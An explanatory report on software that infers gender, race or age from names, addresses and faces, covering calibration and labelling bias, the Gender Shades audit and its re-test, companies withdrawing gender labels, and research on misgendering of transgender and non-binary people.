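# Automated Recognition of Gender, Race and Age: The Objections and What Researchers Use Instead

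## What demographic recognition is and why researchers use it

Demographic recognition is the use of software to assign a gender, race or age to a person from an image, a name or a text. Researchers use it mainly to study discrimination. They may have a hundred thousand loan files or journal articles and want to know whether women or Black people fared worse, but the records don't include gender or race, so they use a program to guess. *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification* (Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore, 2022) lists studies of jury bias, homeownership, the careers of US ambassadors and Alaskan fisheries, all of which used names to classify people by gender.

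Critics object that the guesses are often wrong, and more often for some groups than for others. Many also think it is wrong to assign someone an identity without asking, even when the guess is correct. Partly for these reasons, many researchers instead use census figures, probabilities based on surname and address, or identities that people have declared themselves, although these sources have errors too.

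### How the software assigns a label

Developers start with labelled examples, such as photographs that someone has marked as showing a woman or a man, or posts whose authors gave their age. During training, the program adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Given a new photograph, it then returns a category or a probability for each category. This procedure does not confine the program to relevant features. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which background colours still predicted gender after the experimenters removed the person from the picture.

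Most tools that work from names are simpler and are close to lookup tables. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) use the name Leslie as an example in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*. The developer takes a reference list of names with known genders, such as the US Social Security Administration's records of baby names. If 77% of the Leslies on the list are women, the tool gives every new Leslie a 77% probability of being a woman. Many users then turn this probability into a label by picking the more likely category, so every Leslie is labelled a woman, including the 23% who are not.

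A better program cannot get below that 23% from the name alone, because the name contains no further information. Adding a birth year or a place helps somewhat, since Leslies in Utah differ from Leslies in general, but some Leslies in Utah will still get the wrong label. Other tools use the letters in a name, so they can guess for names that are not on the list. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) describes one of these, Ethnicolr, a public software library that uses a neural network to relate the characters of a full name to race.

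A researcher who only needs to know how many people belong to each group can add up the probabilities instead of labeling each person. If a tool gives each of 1,000 Leslies a 77% probability of being a woman, labeling them counts 1,000 women, while adding the probabilities counts 770. The sum is right only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the people given a 70% probability of belonging to a group do belong to it.

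Labels can be biased even when the probabilities behind them are calibrated. Suppose 1,000 people each have a calibrated 30% probability of being Black and a 70% probability of being white. About 300 of them are Black, but a program that gives each person the likelier label will label all 1,000 white. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, proved that this kind of bias can arise even from a perfectly calibrated model, and that it is guaranteed to disappear only when the model can identify everybody without error. Small groups are usually undercounted, because few of their members have a name or an address that makes the small group the likeliest one. The paper's first recommendation is to keep the probabilities wherever the task allows, but some tasks require a yes-or-no decision about each person, such as whether a political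 campaign sends a voter a leaflet.

Probabilities calibrated for one population can also be badly off for another. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of the American Sociological Association, where women make up 56% of all members, 83% of the section on sex and gender, and 33% of the section on mathematical sociology. A tool calibrated to the whole membership would probably count too few women in the sex and gender section and too many in the mathematical sociology section. Blevins and Mullen (2015), in *Jane, John … Leslie?*, built their method on historical records because the gender people associate with a name can change over the decades, which makes a list from one period unreliable for another.

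### Why the facts are missing

Researchers use demographic labels to measure disparities, which are differences between groups in the average of some outcome. In 2024, for example, US women earned 85% of what men earned, and calculating that figure requires knowing each worker's gender. Auditors look for disparities in loan prices and police stops, and political scientists want to know whether a voter ID law keeps more Black than white voters from the polls.

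In US consumer lending, a creditor "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, published by the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Lawmakers meant to stop intentional discrimination by keeping this information from the people who decide on loans, but its absence also makes it hard to check whether their decisions were fair.

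Mortgages are the largest exception. A separate statute requires mortgage lenders to collect and report race and ethnicity (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). Lenders may also ask for this information as part of a formal test of their own compliance. For small-business loans, collection must begin on January 1, 2028 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026, *CFPB issues final section 1071 rule*). That rule now covers only lenders that make at least 1,000 such loans a year, up from 100 in the earlier version (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*). Of these exceptions, only the self-test applies to an ordinary car loan or credit card.

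France goes further than the US and collects no racial statistics, as a policy of race-blindness. Elsewhere, people may not trust a large institution with the information. If disclosure is voluntary, the data describe only those willing to disclose. In the North Carolina voter file that Dong and colleagues used, about 2.3 million of 8.8 million registered voters had no self-reported race, although the state's form asks for it.

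Asking people directly is also difficult when a dataset is large or historical. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, consider asking more accurate and ethically preferable, but they point out that nobody can survey the authors in a large historical archive. Universities hold records on their staff but cannot redistribute them openly, and *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* gives this as one reason for using names instead.

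Filling such gaps with estimates is called imputation. Dong and Wang reserve the word for estimates that are used to describe or audit something and that support conclusions about groups or institutions but not about individuals. This distinction depends on how the software is used. For example, a method that health researchers developed to study racial disparities in care can also be used to choose which advertisements a person sees.

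### Self-identified, perceived and recorded identity

Whether a guess is right depends on whether the system is guessing a person's self-identified identity, which is what they say they are, or their perceived identity, which is what others take them to be. Official records complicate this because they can contain either.

In US mortgage data, a single column can contain both how applicants described themselves and how lenders' staff classified them. Under the CFPB's *Appendix B to Part 1003*, which instructs lenders on data collection, the lender must ask for ethnicity, race and sex, but the applicant may decline to answer. If the applicant declines in person, the lender's staff record these details on the basis of "visual observation or surname" and must report that they did so. Even the self-reports may vary with the setting. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*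 (Kozlowski et al., 2022) suggests that some people may give a mortgage lender a different race from the one they give the census, which they answer anonymously.

Recorded race can differ greatly from self-reported race. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of datasets covering 24 US states and Puerto Rico in which the race on file was wrong for more than 80% of the people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native.

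California's rules for police stops, reproduced in SF Digital Services' *State of California*, require officers to record the race or ethnicity they perceive and forbid them to ask, despite the usual preference for self-identification. The data are collected partly to detect bias, and an officer who treats Black drivers worse can only act on which drivers they perceive as Black.

In hiring, too, a recruiter who reads a CV sees a name and never meets the applicant. If recruiters mark down people they take for women, a study of that bias needs the gender a recruiter would infer from the name. Dong and Wang mention a woman called Alex, whom a reader might take for a man on paper and for a woman in person. A study of CV screening that used Alex's own answer would count her as a woman although the recruiter treated her as a man, and would understate the bias. A study of interviews would instead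 need the gender that interviewers see. *Author Mentions in Science News Reveal Widespread Disparities Across Name-inferred Ethnicities* (2020) defends its method on similar grounds, arguing that a journalist deciding which scientists to mention probably makes assumptions about a name that match the classifier's output.

This defence holds only if the tool predicts what the people under study would assume, and many studies do not meet that condition. A tool built on baby-name registers predicts the sex officials recorded at birth, which is not quite what a recruiter in a given office would assume. Dong and Wang recommend asking recruiters directly and training the model on their answers.

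The defence also covers only some research questions. Researchers need to know how authors identify if they want to count the women publishing in a field, but how readers perceive those authors if they want to find out whether readers cite apparent women less. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) criticise a study of research papers on language technology for using the same name-based labels for both purposes.

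### The two families of objection

Objections to demographic recognition concern either its soundness or its ethics. On soundness, critics first doubt that an input such as a name reliably indicates the category. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy, and Black and white American parents choose many of the same names. The usual name-based tools cannot identify non-binary people at all because they return only "male" or "female", a limitation that *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the Computer Science* (2025) acknowledges in the tools it uses.

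Wrong labels then distort the results by mixing the groups together. Suppose Black borrowers pay 6% interest and white borrowers 5%. If a tenth of the people labelled white are Black, and a fifth of those labelled Black are white, the averages become 5.1% for the group labelled white and 5.8% for the group labelled Black, and the gap shrinks from one point to 0.7. Xin and colleagues derive this shrinkage for the general case. They also show that a study can overstate the gap, because mistakes about race vary with a neighbourhood's wealth and racial make-up, which also affect prices. Researchers cannot look up the error rate and correct for it. Gautam and colleagues argue that only asking people reveals how often a tool is wrong, and that an error rate from one population does not carry over to another.

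The errors also affect some groups more than others. Van Buskirk and colleagues point out that guessing "male" for every name with no data gives the best accuracy in their setting, with an error rate of 0% for men and 100% for everyone else. Leaving out the doubtful names creates a different bias. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three commercial tools, found that keeping only the confident guesses disproportionately removed people from Asian countries. For faces, the best-known evidence of uneven errors is *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial classifiers by skin type and gender.

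The ethical objections would still apply if recognition became somewhat more accurate. One objection concerns consent. Critics hold that people have the authority to say what their own gender is, and even a correct guess treats it as something for an outsider to determine. A wrong guess also harms people by misgendering them, which means assigning them a gender that is not theirs. Lockhart and colleagues cite research that associates misgendering with poorer health and with violence. They extend the point to race, where people also have a stake in how others classify them.

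Critics also worry that software makes the categories more rigid. People can dispute what others expect of a man or a woman, and those expectations change over time, but a program's dividing line stays the same until its developer changes it. Dong and Wang describe transgender people who run their own photographs through a classifier to learn whether they pass, and who then have to fit a standard that somebody else set. Greater accuracy strengthens the objection to surveillance, because a program that picks out members of a persecuted religious group by name does more damage the better it works.

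Researchers disagree about whether the ethical objections also discredit the measurements. Gautam and colleagues treat the ethical and measurement problems as closely connected, and hold that analysis can be inclusive only if researchers stop inferring gender or race from names. Dong and Wang agree that every prediction of gender is to some degree illegitimate, but deny that this makes every resulting measurement invalid. They draw on the writer Julia Serano's distinction between sexism against women and femininity and sexism against people who depart from gender norms. Imputed gender can reveal the first kind, which often works through appearances, but it mostly misses the second and adds to it. Dong and Wang would allow imputation only where it helps against discrimination in a way that reasonable alternatives, such as matching the data to records in which people state their own gender,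 could not.

That argument seems right for cases like CV screening, where the discrimination is based on a guess about the applicant's gender, race or age. It gives much less support to studies meant to find out who the people in a dataset are.

### What researchers use instead

Most of the alternatives start from a proxy, which is recorded information that stands in for the missing attribute. The most common proxy is an address. The US census publishes population figures by race for block groups (clusters of neighbouring blocks), tracts (several block groups, typically around 4,000 people in total) and ZIP code areas, which are usually larger. Researchers can attach these figures to a street photograph or a message with a known location without classifying anyone's face or words. They must then avoid the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring something about an individual from the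 average of the area. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines the area figures with a surname to give a probability for each racial group, and a variant called BIFSG adds the first name. Other researchers use self-declared identities, for instance from voter registration forms in states that ask for race, either as the data for a study or to check estimates. Some combine the two, using a smaller set of declared identities to work out how far a disparity calculated from probabilities could be from the true one.

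## Gender Shades: face classifiers tested by skin type and gender

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited three commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph. Buolamwini was then a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Gebru had been a Stanford graduate student during the work and had since joined Microsoft, one of the companies they audited.

The project began by accident, after Buolamwini helped build an art installation that people controlled by moving their heads, MIT News reported in *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. The installation's commercial face-tracking program worked so poorly on darker-skinned users that a lighter-skinned member of the team had to give the demonstrations. Buolamwini, who is Black, then submitted photographs of herself to several programs. Some found no face, and those that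 found one consistently got her gender wrong.

### The parliamentarians

Developers test a classifier on a benchmark, a fixed set of images with known labels. Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two existing benchmarks. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, which a US government agency had designed to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% of Adience, a standard test for gender classification. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A.

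The researchers therefore built their own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures, and their portraits are on government websites under permissive licences. The researchers chose these countries because their parliaments ranked high for the share of women and average skin colour differs greatly between the African and European countries. The dataset is 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

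Gender Shades classified skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer and which has six points from light to dark. Three annotators, including both authors, labelled every portrait, and a board-certified surgical dermatologist then decided the final skin type. The paper grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Mistakes of a single point are likely when someone judges skin from a photograph instead of measuring it, but most of them don't move a portrait from one group to the other.

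The annotators assigned gender from each parliamentarian's name, any title such as Mr or Ms, and the portrait, without asking the parliamentarians their gender. The benchmark therefore records perceived gender, and an "error" in the audit is a disagreement with the annotators.

### What the audit found

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through three services that other developers could build into their own software: Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition, and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. They included Face++ because earlier research had found that Asian and Western face recognition systems tended to do better on their own populations. The table gives the share of each group that each product misclassified.

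| Product (2017) | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The 6.0% for Face++ on lighter women is the published figure, but the published totals for all women and for all lighter faces imply something closer to 10%.)

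Every product did worst on darker-skinned women. According to MIT News, two of them were wrong 46.5% and 46.8% of the time for women with the darkest skin (type VI), close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The overall error rates don't show most of this. IBM's was 12.1%, so about 88% of its labels were right, which might look acceptable to a customer. The benchmark contains about 271 darker women, 318 darker men, 296 lighter women and 385 lighter men. At the rates in the table, IBM's program mislabeled 94 darker women, 38 darker men, 21 lighter women and one lighter man. Darker women make up 21% of the benchmark but accounted for 61% of the 154 errors.

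An unbalanced benchmark would have hidden the problem even more. If both programs kept the same error rate for each group on a set of people with the make-up of IJB-A, IBM's overall error would drop from 12.1% to about 5.1%, and Microsoft's from 6.3% to about 2.2%. Both figures would drop only because the test included fewer people from the groups the programs misclassified most often.

Poor photographs are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The European portraits did tend to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, and nearly all the Europeans (96.9%) were lighter-skinned. Default camera settings also often expose light skin better than dark. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, since its portraits were consistent and of good quality and its parliament had the widest range of skin types. They found the same pattern there, with Microsoft's program misclassifying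 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. The comparison is small, however, because the South African set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

"Gender Shades" doesn't prove that skin colour caused the errors. Face++ got only 0.7% of darker-skinned men wrong, so it could evidently process dark-skinned faces. The paper suggests that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman or a man, that were rare in the companies' training photographs. None of the companies had disclosed which photographs they used.

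### Why skin type and not race

Buolamwini and Gebru gave two reasons for not labelling race. People of one race can look very different from each other, so a benchmark could include many Black Americans but hardly anyone with very dark skin. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time, which makes them awkward for a test that covers Senegal and Finland. Skin type is visible in the picture and directly relevant to the camera problem.

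This makes skin type a good label for checking whether a program handles some faces badly. It is a poor substitute for race in a study of lending or sentencing, where people are harmed because of the racial group they belong to or appear to belong to. "Gender Shades" accepts race labels for that kind of audit and gives the prediction of reoffending as an example.

They also acknowledged weaknesses in their labels. Three of the six Fitzpatrick types can apply to people perceived as white, so the scale makes only coarse distinctions among most of the world's population. Later researchers have turned to finer scales. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), for instance, provides a dataset and benchmark for a ten-tone scale. The audit used two genders because the products returned only "male" and "female", and the authors wrote that this does not capture the complexities of gender or transgender identities.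 The companies did not document whether their products were meant to detect gender identity or biological sex.

### The companies' replies and the re-test

IBM replied first. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of its Watson system, told MIT News that the company had a new model, trained on half a million images with a better balance of types. He said IBM had been working on the model for eight or nine months and that it was not specifically a response to the audit.

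In June 2018 Microsoft announced that it had cut error rates by up to 20 times for people with darker skin and by nine times for all women. Its engineers had expanded the training and benchmark data, collected new photographs with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. The company said training photographs must vary in skin tone and also in features such as hairstyle, jewellery and eyewear, which fits the suspicion in "Gender Shades" that skin colour was only part of the problem. Megvii had made no public comment by the end of that month, according to Fortune (2018).

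Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The error rate had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. The difference between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. At IBM it shrank from 34.4 to 16.7, and the new program still misclassified about one darker-skinned woman in six.

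IBM had published a much lower error rate, 3.5% for darker-skinned women, from its own reconstruction of the benchmark. It had counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99%. Leaving out the doubtful cases makes a face classifier look more accurate, as it does for a tool that works from names.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and the program from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%, although their overall error rates were 8.7% and 6.6%. This suggests that public naming pushed the three audited companies to act. The evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The three companies could also have tuned their products to portraits of politicians, since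 the original paper contained enough information to rebuild the benchmark.

### Google and Microsoft withdraw their labels

The audit did not include Google, which offered no public gender classifier in 2017. Google's Cloud Vision service, which lists the things visible in a picture, did return labels such as "man" and "woman" until February 19, 2020. It now returns "person" instead. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* state that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and that the labels therefore conflicted with the company's principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias.

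IBM left the facial recognition business in June 2020, during the protests against racism and police violence in the United States. Quartz, in *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020), traced the decision partly to Gender Shades.

Microsoft followed on June 21, 2022, when it closed the gender and age features of its Face service to new customers. Existing customers had until June 30, 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft withdrew the features for detecting emotion, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup at the same time. It said open access to such predictions could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. It kept the technology for "controlled accessibility scenarios", such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people and people with low vision.

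Microsoft (2022) presented the change as part of a new internal standard requiring systems to be fit for the problems they are meant to solve. Its detailed doubts about validity concerned emotions, because experts disagree on how to define them. On gender, it mainly cited the risk of misuse. Unequal accuracy is unlikely to have been the main reason for the change, because the re-test had put Microsoft's gap at 1.5 points four years earlier.

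Other companies continued to sell services that predict gender and age. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) used two of them, Amazon's Rekognition and Clarifai. The researchers ruled out others because of cost or because the provider kept the images indefinitely.

### How accurate the classifiers are now

Two of the three products in the original audit no longer offer gender labels, so the 2017 error rates are out of date. On ordinary photographs, newer programs agree with the recorded gender almost every time. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the numerical descriptions of faces produced by large general-purpose models that process both images and text. Most of the classifiers reached about 99.9% on AgeDB, a collection of face photographs. That figure is for the whole dataset, though, and the 2017 audit showed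 that accuracy for a particular group can be very different from the overall figure.

Tests that separate the groups still find gaps, with most of the errors falling on women. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three freely available classifiers on faces made with image generators, varying attributes such as attractiveness. On male faces, DeepFace was right at least 98.5% of the time and FairFace at least 99.7%, while InsightFace ranged from 72.5% to 98.8%. Accuracy on female faces depended much more on the attribute. The best result came from FairFace on neutral faces from the newer generator, with 99.8% accuracy for women and 100% for men. A generated face has no gender beyond the one the researchers requested, so these results may not carry over to real people.

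The earlier *My Kind of Woman* (2024) similarly found that Amazon's Rekognition, InsightFace and DeepFace all made more mistakes on women in the "unattractive" category than on those in the "attractive" one, with the widest gap in DeepFace. Such programs seem to do best on women who resemble those in their training pictures.

Accuracy can also get worse when developers change the underlying technology. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, examined a new type of model that answers questions about pictures by filling in the whole answer over several passes instead of writing it word by word. On photographs labelled by gender and race, they found that gender bias ran in opposite directions in different model families, and that accuracy at naming some racial groups fell almost to zero.

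For research, it is more useful to compare the labels with what people say about themselves. *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards* (2025), a study of fashion models' body measurements, inferred gender from names and photographs, then checked the labels against the self-reported gender of 4,378 people. The labels scored 0.95 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong labels and missed members of a group. That is good enough for many comparisons of averages, but fashion models are an easy case because the industry sorts them into women and men and photographs them accordingly.

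None of these studies repeats the original audit on today's commercial products. They support the modest conclusion that a good classifier now matches the perceived gender of most people in clear photographs, and that anyone who wants to use one on a particular population has to test it on that population first.

### Repair the classifiers or drop the task

Buolamwini and Gebru wrote in 2018 that companies should close the error gaps, and many engineers have taken this as the lesson of the audit. Research on closing them continues, for example in *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification* (2025).

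The re-test is the best argument for repair. Three companies greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women within months, and overall accuracy rose as well. Repair also matters to researchers who study how people treat those they perceive as women, because unequal errors can create a false disparity. Suppose a film archive shows darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men for 100 hours each. With IBM's 2017 error rates, a program would count 77 hours for darker women (65 of their own and 12 that belong to darker men) and 93 for lighter women. The researcher would report that darker women get 17% less screen time than lighter women, although their true screen time is equal. With error rates of 1% or 2% in every group, this false gap would almost disappear.

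Critics who want to abandon gender classification argue that equal accuracy solves the wrong problem. A classifier can match the annotators' labels every time and still contradict how the person in the picture identifies, which matters most for transgender and non-binary people. Better accuracy also doesn't prevent misuse. Fixing the errors can cause new harm, because developers need more photographs of the people their programs misclassify. After the audit, IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people pictured.

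Buolamwini has gone beyond calling for better accuracy. In a Boston Globe article that MIT News quotes, she wrote that developers must always have the option to halt a project.

For a general-purpose service, the case for dropping gender classification is stronger than the case for keeping it. The seller cannot see what customers do with the labels, and "person" is enough for most customers. Google's stated reason holds up better as a claim about individuals, because appearance never settles any one person's gender. It is too broad if it means that appearance carries no information about gender, since the programs could not then score as well as they do. The argument for dropping the task is weaker against a researcher who wants to know how audiences see a film, publishes only totals and has measured the errors for each group.

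*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) proposes a compromise in which people can correct the label a system gives them, on the grounds that gender is a matter of self-determination. This could work in an app, where the user is present to answer, but not in a film archive. Even a classifier retrained on better data would miss cues that film audiences use. Dong and Wang point out that audiences also judge a character's gender by voice and by how other characters address them, and a program that works from faces in still frames has access to neither.

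## Misgendering by face classifiers

The error rates in *Gender Shades* measure how often programs disagree with annotators, so they cannot show how often programs contradict people's own descriptions of their gender. Such contradictions matter most to transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth, and especially to non-binary people, who are not simply women or men. In 2018 and 2019, researchers studied the problem by reading engineers' papers, interviewing transgender people and testing commercial products.

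### How engineers defined gender

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) searched the archives of seven leading pattern recognition journals and conferences, up to 2017, and found 58 papers that classified gender from faces. In 28, the engineers were trying to improve gender recognition, and in the other 30 they used it to test a more general method. Keyes checked whether each paper relied, explicitly or implicitly, on three assumptions: that there are only two genders, that a person's gender cannot change, and that the body reveals it.

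| Assumption | Papers on gender recognition | Papers using gender as a test case | All 58 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender is binary | 92.9% | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Gender cannot change | 71.4% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Gender is physical | 82.1% | 40.0% | 60.3% |

The figure for binary gender is the most reliable, because anyone can check which labels a dataset contains. The figure for unchangeable gender depends more on interpretation, and Keyes did the coding alone. For example, one team wrote that a picture tagged as female probably showed "a man in a wig", and Keyes took this to mean that the team had not considered that the person might be trans. Most of the remaining engineers never discussed the matter, so the lower percentages in the table don't show that they held a more open view.

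Keyes also read 12 papers from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, that used gender recognition as a research tool. Most ran social media profile pictures through a commercial product. None mentioned transgender people or any limit in how the product defined gender. One team compared the output with how users described themselves on Twitter. The software's label matched the self-description of 82% of the 2,433 users who used words like "girl" or "mother", and 86% of the 2,033 who used words like "guy" or "father". It contradicted about one self-description in six, although all these users had described themselves in binary terms.

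### What transgender people expected

Also in 2018, *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism*, by Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, reported on telephone interviews with 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology. The interviewers described possible uses of gender recognition software in marketing, security and robotics, chosen to be neither obviously good nor obviously bad. None of the 13 could think of a benefit for the people the software would classify.

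Seven of them thought that being misgendered by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person. Some pointed out that you can correct a person but may never find out how a machine has classified you. Others expected a computer's classification to hurt more because it would seem objective. One man said it would come across as "a more precise mathematical analysis" of him than a stranger's uncertain impression. Three people expected no difference, since people design the machines. The other three thought a machine's mistake would be easier to bear, and one of them said she would just conclude that the machine was stupid.

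Hamidi and colleagues recruited their thirteen interviewees through Facebook groups, personal contacts and fliers in community centres. Because the interviewees were reacting to imagined situations, the interviews can't establish how people would react to a real system. Thirteen interviews also can't establish how common the fears are, though they are good evidence of the kinds of harm people fear. The researchers recommended that designers leave gender out where they don't need it, tell people when a system will classify them, let them refuse, and let them state their own gender. They did not call for an end to gender recognition.

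### A test with self-chosen hashtags

A year after Keyes asked for an audit using pictures of trans people, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker published one in *How Computers See Gender* (2019). They asked seven queer, trans or non-binary acquaintances for words that people use to describe their gender, and picked seven of the 24 suggestions. For each word, they collected 350 public Instagram photos posted with that word as a hashtag. They kept only clear pictures of a single, mostly visible face, which made the test easier than ordinary use.

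The researchers ran the pictures through four commercial gender classifiers and treated the hashtag as the correct answer, with #transman meaning "male" and #transwoman meaning "female". The table shows the share of pictures each product misclassified.

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 0.6% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| #man | 4.6% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
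| #transwoman | 9.4% | 22.6% | 5.7% | 12.9% | 12.7% |
| #transman | 38.3% | 24.0% | 28.6% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(Going by the published counts, Microsoft's 0.0% for #woman rests on 100 photographs instead of 350.)

The products mislabelled about 30% of the trans men, roughly twelve times the rate for people who tagged themselves #man. Most people using #man and #woman were presumably cisgender, meaning their gender matches the sex recorded at birth, but some trans people use those hashtags too. So the true gap between cisgender and trans people may be slightly wider than the table shows.

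Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their programs on too few pictures of trans people and on a narrower range of men than of women, but they had no access to the training pictures. They add that the trans women in their sample may have presented themselves more conventionally, which could also explain the difference in results between trans women and trans men.

The figures in the last row follow from how the classifiers work, not from the test results. Every classifier returned one of two answers, so none could be right about a person who is neither a woman nor a man. The programs also had to return a label, however close the result. Clarifai's program labeled one young woman's picture "female" after rating it 50.0002% likely to be female. For an agender person (someone who has no gender) wearing a T-shirt that read "not cis", Amazon's program returned "female"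 and the other three returned "male".

IBM and Microsoft have since withdrawn their gender labels, so the error rates are for the 2019 versions of their products. Better training pictures might reduce the errors for trans men and women, but the last row would not change as long as the product has only two labels.

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect any of this. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 people includes 500 trans men and a program labels 30% of them as women. Those 150 errors would be 0.15% of the dataset and would barely change a comparison of women's and men's average pay. Some engineers might call that error rate acceptable, but Keyes argues that errors concentrated on one group amount to discrimination, and that trans people are already treated as the exception almost everywhere else.

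### Whether a perfect classifier would still do harm

Critics object to labelling people wrongly, labelling them without asking, and treating appearance as proof of gender. Engineers can reduce labelling errors, so it helps to ask how much of each objection would remain if a classifier never made a mistake.

A wrong label can hurt someone even if nobody acts on it. Keyes cites research linking misgendering to lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of stigma. In one of the Instagram captions, a trans woman complained that someone at a shop had called her "sir" even though she had spent an hour getting ready. Three of the four products also misgendered her. The damage is greater when somebody acts on the label. Engineers had proposed cameras that alert an operator when a person of the "wrong" gender enters a toilet or changing room. Keyes points out that the operator might then demand identity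 papers, send the person away or call the police.

Greater accuracy would not end misgendering by programs that work from faces alone. A classifier that always matched perceived gender would still label a trans man "female" whenever strangers take him for a woman. To match self-identified gender, a classifier would need to give different answers for two people who look alike, one of them a woman and the other non-binary, and a photograph doesn't contain that information. *Fairness through Feedback* adds that some people reject every available category, so no label could be correct for them.

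The objection to labelling people without asking applies to correct guesses too, and accuracy can make matters worse. One technologist whom Hamidi and colleagues interviewed feared software that could "out any trans person". Anyone with a program that could read people's gender identity could do this if they also had those people's birth records.

Efforts to improve accuracy have raised the same problem. To test face recognition on transgender people, researchers built a dataset from videos that trans people had posted online, without telling the people in them. Some of the resulting papers treated hormone therapy as a way to disguise one's face.

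Consent would largely meet this objection. The objection also has less force where nobody sees or acts on the individual labels, as when a researcher counts the labels and then deletes them. People guess each other's gender all the time, but someone who guesses wrong in conversation can apologise and do better, while the subject of a photograph in a research dataset usually doesn't know that anyone has guessed.

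The worry about appearance applies to everyone subject to the classifications, including people the software gets right. Keyes imagines an architect who installs gender recognition at the doors of a new building's toilets. The system works only if every room is for men or for women, so the architect has a reason not to include a gender-neutral one. Some interviewees expected to start judging themselves by the software's standard. One woman asked whether trans people were supposed to change their rib cages and hips. A program that matched perceived gender perfectly would make this worse, because its success would look like proof that gender and appearance are the same thing.

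University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) reports that Scheuerman's team wanted companies to drop gender and use specific labels such as "long hair" or "make-up". This would be an improvement for some customers, such as a cosmetics company that wants to reach people who wear make-up, including men. Dong and Wang point out that anyone who then treats long hair as a sign of womanhood has built another gender classifier. The "long hair" label is therefore a useful substitute only for people who want to know about the hair itself.

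### Letting people correct the label

In *Fairness through Feedback*, Camilla Quaresmini and Giacomo Zanotti propose letting people correct gender recognition software, just as they can correct each other. Without defending gender recognition as such, they argue that a less harmful version is worth designing because companies already use it widely and a complete ban may not be feasible.

Their program looks at a user's photograph and displays a gender label. The user then has five seconds to replace it by typing "man", "woman" or "non-binary". If the user types nothing, or a word that is not on the list, the label stays, so a person who enters "agender" keeps the one the program assigned. The designers say they can easily lengthen the list. They trained the program on pictures labelled only male or female, so at the start every non-binary user would have to correct it.

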